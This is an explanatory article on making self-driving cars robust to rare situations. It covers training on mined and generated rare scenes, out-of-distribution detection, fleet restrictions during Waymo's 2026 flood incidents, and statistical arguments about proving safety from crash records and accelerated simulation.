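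Mining rare scenes can worsen a model's performance in ordinary driving. Engineers often fine-tune an existing model on the scenes they find, and a model that trains only on those can forget what it learned before. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* sets out to measure and reduce this forgetting. Engineers usually guard against it by mixing the rare scenes with ordinary ones, and they then have to decide how many of each to use.

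### Resampling and worst-case losses

Resampling shows the network rare examples more often than they occur. The drawback is that this creates a label shift, so the network learns the wrong frequencies. Suppose a rare object appears in one frame in 1,000, and engineers raise its share of the training frames to one half. The network then meets a vague shape that is 20 times as likely to appear when the object is present. In the resampled data, the probability that the object is there is 95%. On the road, it is

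20 / (20 + 999) ≈ 2%.

A car that acted on the first number would usually brake for no reason. If the network outputs a probability, engineers can correct it by dividing the odds by 999, but they can't make this correction for a planner that outputs only a path.

A second option is to change the loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. For a loss L,

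CVaR = E[L | L > ν],

where ν is the threshold that only the worst 10% of losses exceed, for example. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of examples and 1.0 on the rest, and another has 0.2 on 90% and 0.5 on the rest. The first has the lower average, 0.19 against 0.23. The second has the lower CVaR, 0.5 against 1.0.

In *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019), Glassner, Gispan and colleagues trained a network to plan a car's path over the next 1.5 seconds from a camera image and the car's speed. Their 500,000 examples came from a rule-based driver in TORCS, a racing simulator, and mostly showed straight road, so after ordinary training the network did poorly on bends and parked cars. They then fine-tuned it with conditional value at risk (CVaR), updating the parameters using only the examples in each batch with losses above the 90th percentile.

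After one extra pass through the data, collisions fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to zero. The tests covered about 480 miles, so the earlier rate corresponds to four collisions. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of seeing none over that distance would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so the improvement is probably real. However, loss on the easier examples rose moderately. The tests were also fairly simple, because the only other vehicles were parked.

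CVaR does less for the long tail than this result suggests. Averaging over the worst tenth multiplies the weight of any example by at most ten, so a one-in-a-million scene has a weight of at most ten in a million. Restricting the average to the worst millionth would take batches of millions of examples. CVaR also gives more weight to mislabelled examples when they produce large losses. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the network disagrees with all of them, mislabelled examples make up a tenth of those that CVaR selects. Glassner and colleagues similarly warn that minimising the single largest loss, a more extreme method, may be sensitive to outliers.

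Reweighting has little effect once a large network fits every training example, because almost no loss is left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they minimised the loss of the worst-performing group. The method helped on new data only when they also penalised large weights more strongly or stopped training early.

### Simulated weather and generated scenes

Neither resampling nor CVaR creates a new example. The simplest way to make one is to add weather to a clear recording. For fog, engineers replace each pixel's brightness J with

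J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd)),

where d and β are the object's distance and the fog's density, as before, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. With β = 0.03 per metre and A = 200, a dark car of brightness 60 at 80 metres becomes 187, and a background of 160 at the same distance becomes 196. The labels remain correct, because the car has not moved.

This reproduces the loss of contrast but leaves out many other effects of bad weather, such as drops on the windscreen, headlight glare, and drivers slowing down.

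Generative world models can change the whole scene. They are networks that produce future sensor data from a description of the scene and the car's movements. A recent example comes from Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and partner institutions. Their model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. During training, the researchers mix a real clip x₀ with noise ε,

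xₜ = (1 − t) × ε + t × x₀,

and the network learns to predict x₀ − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. It also receives a map, the car's path, the weather and, for each nearby object, a box in three dimensions, a reference picture and a description in words. The output is matching video from several cameras, together with lidar data.

Cheng and colleagues used a world model to generate clips of trucks that haul large trees. From behind, branches hide almost the whole truck, and they had found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted the model using equal numbers of these rare clips and ordinary ones. To preserve what the model could already do, they froze its original parameters and trained only a small set of added ones. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks, added them to 50,000 real clips,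 and trained a detector on the mixture.

| Training data | Share of tree-hauling trucks found | Mean average precision on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 generated ones | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The gain on the rare case is very large, with no loss on the ordinary set, but the rare test set had only 99 labelled boxes. The detector went from finding one to finding 69, and several boxes may show the same truck. So few real clips exist that the test trucks may also appear in the clips used to adapt the world model, and the paper does not report whether they do. It also does not include a detector trained on the real clips repeated 500 times, which would show how much the generated variety adds. The score does not count false alarms, although many false alarms would probably have worsened the result on the ordinary set.

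Critics object that a simulator trained on ordinary driving has learned least about the rare cases it is supposed to supply. It may generate a realistic-looking horse that moves like a car, or floodwater that does not slow anything down. Some evidence supports this objection. Cheng and colleagues write that general driving data does not guarantee reliable control over rare objects. They also found that a standard technique for making generated images follow their descriptions shifted the distances in the lidar data, so they had to replace the technique. A vision-language model judged that the generated objects matched their written descriptions 59% of the time, compared with 75% for objects in real videos.

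One argument for simulating rare objects is that a handful of real clips can correct the simulator, and engineers specify each object's path, so the simulator does not have to predict it. This argument is strong for a tree-hauling truck, which looks strange but moves like any other truck. It is weaker for a bolting horse, because the path depends on how an engineer thinks horses move. It also doesn't help with cases that nobody has filmed. For those, Cheng and colleagues replaced an ordinary vehicle in a video's first frame with an edited picture of a rare one and used the model to generate the rest of the video, but they did not measure whether such clips improve a detector.

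They leave closed-loop tests, in which a driving model interacts with the generated scene, to future work. *OpenLongTail* did test driving models in closed loop after training them on mixtures of real and generated rare scenes. Models trained on two of the mixtures had the same average collision rate, 5.6%. One collision in 18 scenes would give that rate, so the test may be too small to show which data is better.

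### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Some situations will still be missing from the training data. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag them while the car is driving, so that the car can slow down or request help. The detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score uses the network's own confidence. A classifier calculates a number zₖ for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

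pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

An input counts as unfamiliar if the network's largest class probability for it is low. To test an unfamiliarity score, researchers compute it for familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compare the true and false alarms at every threshold, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes. They usually summarize the results with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 if the score is no better than guessing.

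This score often stays high on unfamiliar inputs. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they compare the known classes with one another and include no option for "none of these". Suppose a sofa on the road produces the numbers 4, 1 and 0 for car, pedestrian and bicycle. The network is 94% confident that the sofa is a car, only because it looks even less like a pedestrian or a bicycle. If the sofa's outline is sharper and all three numbers double, the confidence rises to 99.7%. Training encourages large numbers because they lower the loss on correctly labelled examples, and it does not limit confidence on other inputs. The oversized class regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation.

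MaxLogit avoids part of the problem by using the largest zₖ directly as the score. The zₖ values 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 14, 11 and 10, but MaxLogit rates the first input as less familiar because its largest value is lower. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or train the network to give low confidence on artificial outliers, as in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026). This training works best if real outliers resemble the artificial ones.

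The recent driving benchmark STU tests whether a method can mark every lidar point that belongs to an unexpected object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows its method finding armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats in alleys and on country roads. On forest roads, two earlier scores, MaxLogit and RbA, also marked the tree trunks. The new method avoided this error in the selected scenes shown in the paper. A car using either older score would raise false alarms along a forest road.

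Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, because a camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. Suppose the car meets an unfamiliar hazard once in 100 hours, and the detector catches 95% of such hazards. The table counts each hazard as one alarm.

| False alarms per frame | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 0.003% |
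| 0.1% | 36 | 0.03% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 2.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.036 | 21% |

At 10 frames per second, a detector that is right about 99.9% of ordinary frames would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. These alarms come in groups, because an object that triggers one, such as a tree trunk, stays in view for many frames. If each group lasts 20 frames, 36 false alarms an hour amount to about two interruptions. Requiring several alarms in a row removes isolated errors but not these groups.

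A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs also does not necessarily detect dangerous ones. It may flag a house painted in an unusual colour, which has no bearing on the car's path, and miss the truck carrying traffic lights, because each part of the truck is familiar. Some researchers therefore try to detect only the errors that matter for the vehicle's task, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites several such methods.

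### What the car does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond well to it. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a system in which a reasoning model chooses among paths that a simpler, rule-based layer has already checked. The layer can veto anything else the model outputs. If the car gets stuck, the system prompts the model for a short escape plan.

In an audit of 36 simulated drives, about 33 minutes in total, the veto never triggered because the software converted every request into one of the approved paths before the veto could check it. The car also spent 23% of the time waiting for an escape plan, partly because the reasoning model typically took 11 seconds to answer. The simulator supplied the exact positions of all objects, so perception errors did not cause these delays. Pal had planned a manoeuvre for stopping safely but had not yet built it. The audit covers only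 one prototype, but it shows that a safety layer included in a design may have no effect when the system runs.

### Operating limits after the flood recall

A company can keep its cars away from the conditions that expose a weakness instead of repairing it. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which an automated system is approved to operate. A driverless car that leaves this domain, or develops a fault, has to reach a safe state without a human driver, usually by pulling over and stopping. Engineers call this state the minimal risk condition.

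Waymo restricted the conditions in which its cars could drive on 20 April 2026, the day one of them drove into floodwater in San Antonio. According to the recall report it filed with NHTSA, the company used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It applied both to the whole fleet that day. Training and testing a new model would have taken far longer. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

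A restriction like this works only if the conditions that trigger it are detected in time. On 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta and got stuck. Claims Journal (2026) reports that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flood alerts that Waymo relies on for planning. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the company's other internal triggers had not taken effect either. When the alert is late, the last safeguard is the car's own response to water, which is the weakness the restriction was meant to cover.

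Waymo then suspended its Atlanta service, paused in Dallas and Houston because of forecasts of severe weather, and withdrew from all US freeways while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones (Quartz, 2026). Each measure reduces risk by giving up trips that the cars would mostly have completed safely.

### When conditions change during a trip

Suspending a service does not remove the cars already on the road. If every trip takes 20 minutes, a car carrying a passenger when bookings stop has, on average, ten minutes left to drive, and a street can flood in that time. AJC (2026) reported that one of the newspaper's journalists took two and a half hours to make her usual 20-minute commute in Atlanta because her Waymo got stuck three times in bad weather.

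The car can continue, turn back or stop, and the best choice depends on where it is. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a quiet street but not on a fast road. In rising water, a parked car may float away. Claims Journal notes that the car in San Antonio was swept into a creek. A car therefore has to decide to leave a road while it can still reach somewhere safe, and at 40 mph a turn-off one kilometre ahead is nearly a minute away.

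Waymo had more warning in San Francisco than in Atlanta. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo tracked the forecast before a storm on 18 November and reduced the number of cars on the road. By the time it paused the service at about 11 a.m., one car had blocked a flooded junction and another had broken down elsewhere. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water. Each car is right to refuse to enter deep water, but several stopped cars can block a street that ambulances need.

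The fallback can also be overloaded, because a change in conditions often affects the whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed some cars and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park.

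A small excess of requests can cause such a backlog. Suppose ten people each answer a request in 15 seconds, or 40 a minute in total. If 60 arrive every minute, 600 are waiting after half an hour, and a new request waits 15 minutes. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. This shortens the queue but also removes a human check from some of the crossings where the software is least certain.

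Five days after the November storm, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service before the next storm arrived. Forecasters expected heavy rain and the highest tides of the year, and the city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). Stopping early keeps cars from being caught mid-trip only if someone can forecast the danger, so it would not have helped with the power cut and would not help with a burst water main.

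## Measuring safety when failures are rare

Waymo's cars have driven into floodwater and past stopped school buses, but they are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo argues roughly that the fragility of neural networks no longer matters because the car as a whole copes with it. Its fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it regularly meets hazards that a single driver rarely sees, and its crash rate would not be so low if it handled many of them badly. The opposing view is that a crash record covers only what has already happened, to past versions of the software, on roads and in weather that the company chose.

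### The rule of three

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than three per 100 million miles.

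Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this to the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars are no worse than that, a company needs

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Stronger claims need far more. Some commentators want autonomous cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers, as Liu and Feng note, and proving that would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because a count of N varies randomly by about √N and 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

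By June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But the calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system.

### What a software update does to the evidence

From October 2025 to June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 15 million miles a month. If each software release stayed in use for two months, it would cover about 30 million miles. If there were no deaths in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the human average. Driving enough miles to show that a release was as safe as the human average would take so long that the company would have replaced the software several times by then.

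Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and points out that researchers also pool data across manufacturers when they study older safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the fleet has prevented so far. It is less informative about the release a car is running today, because retraining can change how a network behaves in rare conditions without changing its average score, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

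Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, though, since a new release usually shares most of its design and training data with the previous one. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, a researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except its mileage. Developers always have other grounds for confidence before they put a car on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

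Suppose engineers think a release is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and it then drives 50 million miles without a death. If they initially put the probability that it is more dangerous at 10%, they should now lower it to 4%. If they started at 50%, they should lower it only to 26%. Whether the clean record is reassuring therefore depends on what they knew beforehand.

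### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet needs fewer miles to compare injury rates than death rates. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted it. The study covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

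For the human baseline, the researchers took crashes and distances driven in the same counties in 2023 and used traffic counts to divide the distances by hour and day. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were roughly two to six times the overall average. Waymo's cars drive relatively often at night and in dense districts, and human drivers with the same pattern would have 1.41 to 1.71 times as many crashes as the average. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's cars had:

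- 82% fewer crashes with any injury (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%)
- 86% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (80% to 93%)
- 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%)

The adjustment for time and place favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be between 69% and 75%.

Waymo publishes newer figures on its website, covering the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts and assume that the figure for human drivers is exact.

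| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

This baseline comes from police reports and counts passenger vehicles on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, but it does not adjust for the time of day. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. The confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty in that estimate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

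Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 single-vehicle crashes instead of 72. They had 88 rear-end crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### An independent check

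For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, the insurers' research body that tested pedestrian braking, read descriptions of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from several companies. They judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. The 95% interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.25 to 0.40.

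The method is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo cars struck the vehicle in front twice and were struck from behind 13 times. Waymo's rate of striking others was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being struck was 40% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was only 35% below the human rate, compared with 76% below in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable may explain the difference between the cities. The study's own data support this, because the reduction in San Francisco was 76% for injury crashes alone.

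About half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The empty cars can explain only part of the difference in injuries, because crashes that set off an airbag, which do not depend on anyone being in the car, fell by a similar amount.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers driverless vehicles from every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. It finds a mix of crash types consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But only Waymo publishes adequate mileage figures, so the paper can't estimate the other companies' crash rates, and Waymo's good record is not evidence about theirs.

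### Roads, weather and deaths

All of these crash-rate comparisons exclude freeways, so they do not cover the roads where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. The Waymo driving they do cover was probably also at low speeds. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, 45% on roads with limits of 30 to 40 mph, and none on roads with limits above 45 mph. At least 19% of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, even with freeways excluded. These are shares of crashes rather than of miles driven, but they suggest that the human baseline includes faster roads than Waymo's cars usually drove on.

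None of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo has paused its service before or during some storms that people in the baseline drove through. The pauses can hardly account for Waymo's lower crash rate, because only 5% of the human crashes happened on wet roads. But because of the pauses and the lack of snow, the record contains little evidence about severe weather. Only 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads. The record covers darkness better, since 26 of the 64 crashes happened in the dark.

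Fatal crashes are still too few to compare. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. They were in none, but average human drivers would have a 33% chance of the same result over that distance.

At the human rate, the expected number of fatal crashes rises to six over 271.3 million miles. A record of none would be strong evidence of an improvement. Two would weaken that evidence, because the 95% upper limit would be 6.3 and the human rate would still be possible. The count includes crashes that another driver caused. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference, and it does not report deaths separately. Instead, it cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software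 avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations covered ways that human drivers cause fatal crashes, and a neural network might cause them in other ways.

### Can a good record hide fragility?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars prevent injuries on the streets they use. It is weaker evidence that their neural networks are robust, because the crash rate also depends on lidar and radar, remote staff, a separate check on each trajectory, and the company's decisions to suspend service in storms.

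A low overall crash rate can also hide a situation that the car always gets wrong. Suppose one kind of situation occurs once every ten million miles and causes an injury crash each time. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would include about 27 such crashes. Eliminating them would raise the overall reduction in injury crashes only from 82% to 85%. The record also provides almost no evidence about resistance to adversarial examples, because a fleet that nobody has seriously attacked can have few crashes and still be easy to fool.

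Even so, a car can be worth using without being able to handle every situation. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite an estimate by RAND, a policy research organisation, that introducing cars just 10% safer than the average human driver could prevent about 600,000 deaths in the United States over 35 years. Fragility would still matter in such cars because it determines how many of the remaining crashes engineers could prevent and whether the benefit will carry over to new places.

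### The heavy-tail ceiling

Developers usually improve a fleet by driving it, finding failures and fixing them. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may stop working before the cars are safe enough. If there are very many kinds of dangerous surprise, each extremely rare, then fixing the ones that have occurred hardly reduces the chance of another.

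Let kind i occur at a rate of λᵢ per mile, and suppose engineers permanently fix each kind after its first appearance. After n miles, the expected rate of surprises that nobody has fixed is

the sum of λᵢ × e^(−λᵢn) over all kinds.

Two hypothetical fleets each fail once every 10,000 miles. The first has 100 kinds of failure, each of which occurs once per million miles. After 10 million miles, its engineers have almost certainly seen and fixed them all. The second has a million kinds, each of which occurs once per 10 billion miles. After the same distance, its engineers have fixed about 1,000 kinds, which has reduced the failure rate by only 0.1%. Because the fleets' early failure rates are the same, engineers can tell them apart only by whether old failures recur or new ones keep appearing, which is what the Good-Turing estimate measures.

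Koopman concluded that a car needs to recognise when it does not understand a situation and remain safe anyway. The second fleet is an extreme case, because a single fix often covers many related kinds. A network that learns to avoid one fallen tree will probably avoid others. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that a fix never introduces a new failure.

The main reply is that human drivers also fail in rare conditions. Waymo (2026) notes that human drivers' fatal crash risk rises sharply late at night and at weekends because of fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. A fleet whose safety stops improving at some level could still be much safer than human drivers. Waymo's record suggests that any such limit is well above average human performance, at least for injuries on city streets.

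This is a good answer to whether human drivers should be replaced, but it does not rule out a ceiling. A tired or drunk driver fails in familiar situations, whereas Koopman is concerned with unfamiliar ones, where an alert person may do better than a network. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate than theirs does not make a car "safe". The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, but Waymo's failures in Phoenix and the Bay Area were clustered.

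### Making dangerous encounters more frequent

If dangerous encounters are too rare to wait for, a simulator can produce them more often and correct for having done so. The method is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a traffic sequence x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the test. Then

crash probability = average over the test runs of [1 if the car crashes, otherwise 0] × p(x)/q(x).

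Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once per million miles, and the simulator raises this to once per 100 miles. In 100,000 simulated miles, the car meets about 1,000 of these manoeuvres and crashes in 50. Each crash is weighted by 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 0.0001, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0001/100,000, or one crash per 20 million miles. In ordinary driving, the car would need to travel a billion miles to have 50 such crashes.

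This is harder in dense traffic because the weight p(x)/q(x) is a product of one ratio for every altered decision by every simulated driver, and a few very large weights can dominate the average. If each altered decision multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, then 100 of them multiply it by nearly 14,000. Liu and Feng explain that most earlier methods could therefore handle only short scenes with few road users.

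Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to decide when and how a simulated driver should do something dangerous. During training, they removed the moments when nothing critical was happening and joined the critical ones together, so that the network learned only from informative steps. Apart from the dangerous actions, the simulated drivers behaved as in recorded traffic. The researchers then tested a real automated car, surrounded by simulated vehicles, on highway and urban test tracks. They reported that the method measured the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

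With a speed-up of 10,000, a developer could replace 275 million test miles with 27,500 and repeat them for every software release. But the reweighting corrects only for changes that the developer deliberately makes to the traffic in the test. If dangerous cut-ins happen four times as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes they cause will be a quarter of the true rate, however many runs the developer adds. Liu and Feng warn that small absolute errors in modelling such rare behaviour can be serious. An event with zero probability in the model, such as a truck dropping traffic lights, never appears in the test, so accelerated testing does not remove Koopman's ceiling.

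It also tends to bypass perception. On a test track, a car's sensors cannot detect simulated vehicles, so the software has to supply their positions. *TeraSim* (2025), which simulates whole traffic environments, likewise gave the planner of the open-source system Autoware the true positions of surrounding objects. In about 6,000 test runs, Autoware crashed 0.00416 times per mile, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. This estimate excludes crashes caused by perception failures, such as those due to fog, glare or a sticker on a sign.
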